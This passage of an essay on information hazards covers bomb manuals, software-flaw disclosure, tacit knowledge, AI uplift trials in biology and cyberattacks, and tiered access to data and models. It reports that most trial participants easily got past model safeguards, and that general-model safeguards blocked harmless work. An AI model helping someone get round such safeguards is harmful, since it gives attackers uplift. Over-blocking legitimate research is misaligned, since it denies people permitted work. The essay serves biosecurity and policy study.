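Someone has to separate the dangerous details from the embarrassing ones, and officials who do this in private can easily keep both secret. That seems a good reason to have outsiders with clearance check their decisions, though it is a weaker reason to publish weapon designs.

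### When censors misjudge harm

Müller himself gives examples of censors who were wrong. Moral guardians used to warn that certain books would encourage homosexuality or masturbation or weaken religious faith, and many readers now find these warnings quaint. He concludes that a censor would first have to be sure that the material does harm.

He wrote this about information that supposedly corrupts people's character. The same standard would permit almost all dangerous information, because nobody can be certain that a particular bomb manual will lead to a bombing. Müller needs a lower standard of proof for information that could kill people, and a lower standard leads to more mistakes.

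The harm done by bomb manuals is hard to measure. Holland (2005), in *Inherently Dangerous*, notes that nobody ever verified the widespread belief that the Oklahoma City bomber of 1995 had learned his methods from the Internet, though investigators did find two printed manuals among his possessions. After the bombing, Congress asked the Justice Department to study the question. The department's 1997 report cited at least 30 bombings and four attempts, from 1985 to mid-1996, in which investigators recovered instructions that the suspects had got online. But the department acknowledged that it had no data linking the rise in bombings to the availability of instructions.

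These findings don't settle much. A suspect who owned a manual might have managed without it. But one bomber admitted working from a description in a mainstream magazine, so at least some attackers do use what they read. And the history of exaggerated fears about bomb manuals is a poor guide to the risk from engineered viruses, where a censor who wrongly allows even one publication could lead to far more deaths.

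### Suppression that draws attention

*Spycatcher*, the book that Bostrom considered rather dull, was the memoir of Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5. Margaret Thatcher's government went to court in Australia to stop its publication and obtained orders against newspapers in England. The book came out in the United States in 1987 anyway, and British travellers brought copies home. The government's legal action gave the book more publicity than Wright's publisher could have afforded.

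Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Knoll describes nuclear "hobbyists", Hansen among them, who set out to prove that the supposed secret was not secret. The government's lawsuit also signalled to every foreign weapons programme that Morland's article was worth reading.

However, the famous cases are mostly failures, because successful suppression rarely makes the news. If officials quietly persuade a writer to leave out three paragraphs, no newspaper reports it. These cases therefore can't show how often suppression works. *Spycatcher* is also a poor guide to weapon designs, because most of its buyers wanted gossip about spies and could do little damage with it. The cases do suggest that a public court battle is a bad way to keep something quiet, particularly once copies are in circulation. A private request before publication is less likely to draw attention.

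### Software flaws and the case for openness

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing the machines in every unit takes much longer. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is now standard in cryptography. Designers publish their methods so that outsiders can look for weaknesses, and keep only the keys secret.

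The principle is advice to designers about what to assume, and it doesn't imply that whoever finds a weakness should publish it immediately. It also depends on having a key that can be changed, and a lethal virus has no equivalent.

In the 1990s, many researchers complained that software companies ignored private reports of flaws or answered them with legal threats. A company loses little by leaving a flaw unfixed if its customers don't know about it. Supporters of *full disclosure* therefore published all the details at once. Customers could then protect themselves, perhaps by turning off the faulty feature, and the company had a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly. But as Müller points out, "If one publishes this, hackers will use it."

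Most researchers now follow a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and sets a deadline, then publishes when it passes, whether or not a repair is ready. The private notice gives the company time to write a repair, and the deadline gives it a reason not to wait forever. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014.

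### The test of 2026

In 2026, AI strained this compromise by making flaws much easier to find. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. A second count was 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, which suggests that publication helps them less directly than Müller feared. But that share held steady while the number of published flaws doubled, so the number of exploited flaws grew too, reaching 1,363 by mid-November. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that the security team Cisco Talos found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, while additions to the US government's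 list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers had already used.

Other figures are less reassuring. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, never shows exploited flaws as a share of those published. More organisations can now register flaws, which raises the published total without making anyone less safe.

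The two counts often cover different flaws as well. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, but fewer than half of them had a 2025 number. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* counts only that year's flaws, which gives 422, or about 1%. The 1.4% is best taken as a sign that attackers ignore nearly all published flaws, but it doesn't measure how much damage they do with the rest.

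#### How fast attackers move

Attackers are getting quicker to exploit the flaws they choose. According to Cornelißen, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security firm CrowdStrike found that when someone had published a working demonstration of the attack, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

Some attackers act almost immediately, without waiting long for a demonstration. After VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a program that clinics use for patient records, it set up decoy copies of the program. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after the flaws received their catalogue numbers.

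The difference between 80 days and 48 hours suggests that someone who finds a flaw should usually announce it and the repair first, and hold back the working attack. Holding back the attack may help less as AI gets better at turning a short description into one. In 2025, VulnCheck tracked attack code for 10,480 of that year's flaws, but some of it was AI-generated and did not work.

Withholding information can also do harm. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks first came to light because criminals were already exploiting them. Keeping such a flaw secret would mainly have hidden it from the victims.

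#### More flaws than anyone can fix

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can write the fix before the deadline. AI makes that harder because it can find flaws faster than software maintainers can deal with them. One source of reports is Glasswing, a programme in which the AI company Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 catalogued flaws by 9 November 2026, about 0.5% of the year's total, yet complained in the title of its review that Glasswing "overwhelms maintainers". If maintainers can't keep up, a strict 90-day deadline will make unrepaired flaws public. But without any deadline, some flaws might go unrepaired for years while attackers search for them with similar tools.

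In October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, decided to accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. They kept the private channel for serious flaws. More than 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were below the serious level. Openness is sensible when there are many small problems, because a minor flaw gives attackers little and the public can help a good deal.

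### When publication helps defenders more

Publication helps defenders more than attackers when a repair exists and most users can install it before many attacks begin. Suppose 1,000 clinics run the same faulty program and attackers will strike two days after the flaw becomes public. If a repair is ready and 900 clinics install it on the first day, publication leaves 100 exposed. If the maker still needs 60 days to write the repair, all 1,000 are exposed for 58 days, unless they can do without the program.

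Secrecy is less useful once a company has released a repair, because skilled attackers can compare the old version with the new one and work out what changed. An announcement then mostly helps users who have not yet installed the repair, who learn why they should hurry. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Many hospitals and small firms could not move that fast.

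The case for withholding the details and publishing only a warning is stronger when a repair exists but takes years to install everywhere. This was done in late 2026 for newly discovered weaknesses in cryptography. Withholding the details protects users far less if attackers already have them, and even users without a repair may be able to disconnect the faulty system.

A company can fix some software flaws overnight, but developing a vaccine against a lethal virus takes months at best, and then billions of people have to receive it. Publishing the virus's sequence may help scientists develop the vaccine, but it would not give everyone else an immediate fix.

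## The view that written instructions are not the main barrier

Müller thinks practical obstacles have limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than any lack of information. Designing one is hard, he writes, but building one also takes high-tech equipment and raw materials. He quotes a 2001 newspaper report that put the number of terrorist organisations capable of developing a rudimentary atomic bomb at more than 100, but none of them has set one off in the 25 years since.

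Some people apply the same reasoning to dangerous information in general. They think a lack of materials, equipment and practised skill stops most would-be attackers, so one more published document changes little. In the formula for the chance of at least one misuse, they would give *p* a very small value. If they are right, governments should put more effort into controlling materials, for example by screening DNA orders, as Esvelt proposed.

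In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country would need, besides the will, to become a nuclear power. His list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to test a device. He calls the list incomplete, but it does not include blueprints.

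### Skill that instructions leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not convey. Someone can read an accurate description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. Physics Today quotes a definition by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store, and copy without meeting one another.

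In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge was crucial to making nuclear weapons, drawing on the weapons' history and their designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they gave the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists first thought that the hard part would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he didn't expect designing the bomb to be very difficult. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

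MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the last designers retired without training anyone, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense. The documents would still be in the archives, but anyone using them to build a bomb would have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, using the histories of state programmes such as the Soviet and Iraqi ones. She argued that secrecy held these programmes back, because it kept scientists from working side by side and learning from one another.

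The usual terrorist example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. It had plenty of money and several members with scientific training. In 1993, it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Scientists later found that the cult had used a strain meant for animal vaccines. Poor laboratory technique had little to do with that mistake, since even a skilled technician can't make a harmless strain deadly by growing it well. The cult's nerve gas also killed people even though it was impure. Its failure with anthrax is therefore good evidence that money and textbooks are not enough, but weaker evidence that it lacked tacit knowledge in particular.

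### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the *Nth Country Experiment*, a US government test of how far public information could take a bomb designer (National Security Archive, 2025). The Archive's account accompanies newly declassified records of the project. Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then, and officials wondered which "Nth" country would be next.

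The laboratory hired two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The physicists had to design a weapon powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations, using only unclassified sources. They could use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared the physicists might learn from an expert's raised eyebrows that they were on the wrong track.

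The project took three years, two more than planned. The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler type used on Hiroshima, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By their final report, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. The bomb was too big for a missile but would fit in a truck. After their last briefing at Livermore, they learned that their design would have produced an explosion on the scale of the one at Hiroshima.

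This is strong evidence against relying on secrecy to keep a basic bomb design from a determined state. People without weapons experience worked one out from public sources about twelve years before the government took *The Progressive* to court. However, *The Progressive* had described a hydrogen bomb, and the Livermore physicists saw no way to design a credible one without testing.

But nobody built the bomb. The project's report estimated that a plutonium plant would cost about $60 million to build, at the prices of the time, and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The experiment therefore supports Müller's remark about materials. It is much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the physicists never had to cast explosives or machine plutonium, where a lack of practice would have shown.

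The three men were also unusual. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested that they could not. These three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had an advantage over the scientists at Los Alamos because they knew a bomb could be built. That knowledge, an "idea hazard" in Bostrom's terms, had been public since 1945.

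The government still withholds the list of public documents that the physicists used. Anyone could read each document, so the list is an attention hazard. The National Security Archive, which works to get government records released, has appealed against some of the redactions. But it wrote that the case for giving weapon designs special protection was hard to fault. It also described access to nuclear materials as the biggest barrier to proliferation.

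### How much one more document adds

The *marginal contribution* of a piece of information is how much it adds to what a person could already find or do. A detailed map of a dam on a government website adds almost nothing if anyone can buy the same map in a shop or walk along the dam with a camera.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies took many maps and other geographical data off their websites. In 2004 RAND, an American research institute, published *Mapping the Risks*, a study of whether such data helped attackers. RAND's researchers examined 629 geographical datasets that federal agencies had made public. Fewer than 6% looked potentially useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to get elsewhere. The researchers found none that were essential to an attacker.

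RAND's question is a good one to ask before restricting anything, but a small contribution can still matter. Suppose an attack requires someone to work out a plan, get the materials and do the laboratory work, and a determined beginner has a one-in-five chance of managing the first, one in ten for the second and one in twenty for the third. If these chances are independent, the beginner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding at all three. If a new source of advice then raises the chance of a good plan to four in five, the overall chance quadruples to one in 250, even though planning was already the easiest step.

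Information can add a lot of risk without being the main barrier. But it adds little if most people could already make a good plan. The ability to plan and the ability to do the laboratory work may also be linked, because people skilled enough to do the work could probably have planned it without help. In that case, better advice mostly gives good plans to people who can't carry them out.

Judging documents one by one can also mislead, because small contributions add up, as Esvelt pointed out about citing hazardous papers. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can combine scattered sources and answer questions about them.

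### Novices answering questions

Researchers who study AI call a model's marginal contribution *uplift*. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it as how much better a non-expert can plan or carry out an attack with a model than with public tools alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word because it assumes that AI helps people, when a trial might find that they do worse with it.

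The largest gains have come from tests done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard questions and programming tasks from eight sets related to biological risks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy answered the written questions, with models for some and only the Internet for others. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer tasks, each with or without models. The longest took up to 13 hours.

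The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy with models was roughly three and a half times as high as without them. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and expert virologists scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor novices who took longer.

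The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices sometimes overruled good advice or failed to ask for it. Nearly 90% of the participants with access to models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

One set of tasks, a long virology exercise, showed no gain from using models. The group without them scored 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that much of the models' usual advantage comes from finding the right literature, and that this advantage disappears once a person has it. That explanation would fit the idea of marginal contribution very well, but the exercise can't confirm it, because some participants' instructions were incomplete and the models refused some requests.

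Planning an attack takes more than answering questions correctly. Gupta and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Amazon, asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used an unreleased AI model and who had used only web search. Gupta's team counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans improved the least.

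A model could fail this demanding standard while still giving some help. Amazon added safeguards before release and found that the model no longer passed the threshold for radiological plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

### Novices in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025. That summer, the research group Active Site tested whether such models would help beginners do virology work.

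Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the Internet and 77 to use both the Internet and the leading models, including o3, with the usual safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, they all spent four hours a day in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

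Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without. These numbers are too small to show that advice isn't what beginners lack. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

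The partial results mostly favoured the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the four main tasks. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

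It is hard to say how this applies to a real attacker. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, but it allowed no homework and stopped after eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

Even a much larger effect in the laboratory might not raise the danger in proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A doubling would still be very serious.

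### Why written tests and laboratory work give different results

A written question usually states, in an expert's words, the facts needed to answer it. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues think many novices lacked the background to do this. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never gave the models a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

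Laboratory work is also a chain of steps. Someone who gets each of five steps right 80% of the time will complete all five only about 33% of the time. The same person would score 80% on a test that gives credit for each correct answer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the notebooks of the trial's participants and their conversations with the models, and found that the obstacle was something other than tacit knowledge. Many people had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 finished the task, so most appeared to have failed at the assembly.

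But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, which better models can correct, though they can't improve a user's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

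Newer models still have trouble with complete plans. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested them on designing whole procedures for copying and assembling DNA. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%, and it failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks that asked for a laboratory protocol. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. More often, it missed a check that an experienced biologist would make routinely but a novice would probably miss too.

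Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, so it would be unwise to count on inexperience for protection.

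The trial partly supports this. More than half of the group without models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few of the same people completed the whole core sequence. Jia and colleagues also point to the many thousands of students who learn laboratory work every year, but most of those students have teachers, whom a lone attacker would lack.

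An attacker might also get around a lack of skill. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and that physical skill is still a substantial barrier. But they also describe experiments in which a model wrote instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA correctly. A group can pool its members' skills, and a trained insider may need only a little advice. The trials of novices are weak evidence about either case.

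### When the information is the tool

The argument that materials and skill are the main barrier is weakest for software. Müller writes that if people could download and copy nuclear weapons like programs for breaking into computers, a terrorist group would already have used one. Someone who downloads a working attack program needs only a computer and a target, without special materials or practice. The programmer's skill comes with the program. Schneier calls this *technique propagation*.

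This applies much more to a finished program than to advice about writing one. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted computer break-ins and half of the participants had AI models. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical experience, though differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. The novices' largest gains were on the opening questions, so the models seem to have helped them mainly to get started.

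The models in that trial dated from 2025, and it may be getting easier to turn a description of a program into a working copy. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only a partial description of how a tool works, in part to limit misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run software by themselves, can re-create such tools from public information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if agents can do this, keeping the tool itself private may no longer prevent its misuse.

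## Limited circulation among vetted people

*Limited circulation* means sharing information only with vetted people who need it. It is the middle position between publishing dangerous information and suppressing it, and Müller concludes in favor of it. He writes that information that would have nasty consequences in the wrong hands should stay "in the right hands, if any".

Müller wants to keep a few specialists because no restriction is perfect. Sooner or later somebody will use a poison or plant a bomb, and the victims and the police will need expert help. He wants the specialists to know as much as possible, but he also wants someone to control how they use that knowledge, because computer security experts, for example, would make the most dangerous hackers.

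He doesn't explain who would choose the specialists or how the information would reach them. His example of writing for specialists is a 1988 article in which the forensic psychiatrist Park Dietz reviewed manuals on poisoning and product tampering. It appeared in a forensic journal. Such a journal may put off casual readers, but nobody vets its subscribers, and anyone with access to a good library could read the article.

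### Deciding what to share

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, thought it was a mistake to treat every case as a choice between openness and secrecy. Much biological information has both good and bad uses, and the danger depends on who might get it. The same finding could be hazardous if a rogue state learned it and harmless if a terrorist without a laboratory did. They made three recommendations:

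1. Try to predict which work will produce hazardous information before anyone does it.
2. Work out how much the information would help both good and bad actors.
3. Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors compared with the good ones.

One suggested way to judge how much a finding would help an attacker is to think of a dangerous project as a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Another suggestion is to look ahead, because a finding that nobody can use today may become usable when a laboratory technique gets cheaper.

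One case is mousepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even vaccinated mice. Some people feared that someone could do the same to smallpox. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another team might otherwise unknowingly make a much more dangerous virus. Some experts also welcomed the paper because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox, in case a vaccine alone was not enough.

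Lewis and colleagues were more doubtful. They thought disclosure needed stronger reasons because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, and the paper gave a motivated attacker a large part of the knowledge needed to make one. Another group at the same Australian institution argued that the result had been predictable. If so, people could have discussed the danger before the experiment produced any findings to withhold.

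In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. With the journal's permission, they kept the toxin's genetic sequence out of public databases because there was no treatment. But this also kept it from most of the laboratories that might have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The excessive caution had probably delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it first seemed. A circle of vetted people therefore has to include some who don't already believe the original claim and can check it.

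### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt at limited circulation in biology concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Between 2003 and 2018, the WHO recorded 860 confirmed human cases, 454 of them fatal. That is a fatality rate of 53%, though Lewis and colleagues give 58%, and mild cases may have gone uncounted, which would make the true rate lower. The virus did not spread reliably from person to person, and researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so.

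In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version of H5N1 that was contagious among ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work, asked its biosecurity advisory board to review both papers.

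In December 2011, the board that had unanimously supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus recommended withholding research for the first time. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the government to find a way to give those details to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous changes in wild bird flu.

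The government had no such system. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of basic research were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. Federal policy was to classify the exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2006). Classification suits a weapons laboratory whose staff have security clearances, but it was poorly suited to a Dutch team's findings about a virus that health officials were tracking in Egypt, Vietnam and Indonesia. Someone would have had to decide which foreign laboratories could have the details, deliver them securely and stop the recipients from passing them on.

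In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of experiment, which lasted about a year. In February, the WHO brought together a small group in Geneva, most of them flu specialists. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no quick way to set up a system for selective sharing.

At the end of March, the advisory board looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and in April it granted him one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

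The board reversed its decision partly because there was no system for sharing the details selectively, so cutting them from the papers would have kept them from health officials as well as attackers. The board had also learned that the virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested, and that the details might help with surveillance. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a dilemma in which one of the "bad actors" is nature. Publication could help someone misuse the virus, but secrecy makes it harder to notice if the wild virus is becoming more contagious.

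The board also started very late. By December, Fouchier had described his main result at a conference, and the journals and their reviewers had the papers. Anyone who followed the months of public argument afterward knew which two papers to look out for. For this reason, Esvelt later proposed reviewing risky plans in advance.

### Managed access to one paper's data

*Science* faced a similar problem in October 2025, but this time someone had built a system for handling it. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft had used AI tools to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer. When the team tested the software that DNA companies use to screen orders, it missed many of the altered sequences. The team told the software's makers privately and helped them improve it before publishing, much as researchers do with software flaws. The improved software still missed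 about 3% of the sequences that the team thought most likely to work.

The published paper explains the problem and the solution. A separate non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the hazardous data and code, sorts them into tiers by danger, and reviews who requests them and why. The arrangement included funding to keep it running and a procedure for releasing the material once it is no longer hazardous.

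This is roughly what the flu papers lacked, but the problem here was also easier. Most readers needed to know only that the old software had a gap and that a repair existed. Those who needed the sequences were mainly a few software makers and researchers. The details of the H5N1 work were much of what made it useful, and many health laboratories around the world could have used them.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

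Making a special arrangement for each paper would be slow if hazardous data became common. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed standing rules instead in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They worry that someone could use such data to train an AI model to design more dangerous viruses. Early experiments suggest that biological models do worse on virus-related tasks when developers leave virus data out of training, so controlling new data might limit what such models can do.

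Their proposal has five *Biosecurity Data Levels*:

| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | A managed account, with a record of its use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Proof of identity |
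| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

Each level adds technical controls to those of the level below. At level 1, the organisation holding the data would limit how much anyone can download at once and watch for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of downloads in the week before someone leaves their job. Level 2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks that could help trace a leaked copy.

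At levels 3 and 4, researchers would mostly run their programs on a secure computer that holds the data, rather than getting a copy, and would take away only results that had passed a check. Researchers in England already study patients' health records this way through OpenSAFELY. The organisation could also plant fake records that no honest project would need, and set up an alert for when anyone opens them.

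The rules would apply only to newly created data, and what is already public would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly could then save many lives. That seems sensible, but some of the most useful data about a dangerous virus would then become public when people are most interested in it.

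The levels may also restrict the wrong data. The strictest ones mostly cover measurements of how changes to a virus affect it, on the assumption that a model can't predict these effects from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If that approach works widely enough, they would have to revise the levels.

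### One AI model in two versions

Companies have begun to apply limited circulation to AI models as well as data. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

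The company had introduced this split in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that in the first version, a weaker model answered when someone asked Fable about certain risky topics. Mythos had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of people who defend computer systems and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasoning close to Müller's. The ability to find and fix a security flaw can also be used to exploit one, so the company blocks most security work on its general models, but defenders still need the best tools.

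Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes three kinds of access for security work. *Defense Access* is for people who investigate attacks or study malicious software. Individuals can apply with an identity document, and the company aims to answer within two days. *Red Team Access* is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They need evidence of their work and background checks on their staff, and can have up to 75 users. *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden to everyone.

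A vetted user gets answers from Mythos without getting a copy of it, so the company can look for misuse and cut off the user's access. Nobody can do that with a document once a person has copied it. But the company can't take back what the user has learned, or a program the model wrote for them.

Safeguards on the general version also block harmless work. In August 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes. Anthropic still barred work in fields like virology and toxicology. Many of the specialists Müller had in mind are probably among the people most affected by the remaining blocks, so the scheme depends heavily on whether they can get the other version.

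### How long a group can keep a secret

Suppose 50 people have a dangerous document, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it through malice, carelessness or a stolen laptop. If the chances are independent, the chance that nobody leaks it over ten years is 0.999 to the 500th power (50 people times ten years), or about 61%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39%, even though each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret for the whole decade.

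With 10 people, the chance of a leak over ten years would be about 10%. With 500, it would be about 99%.

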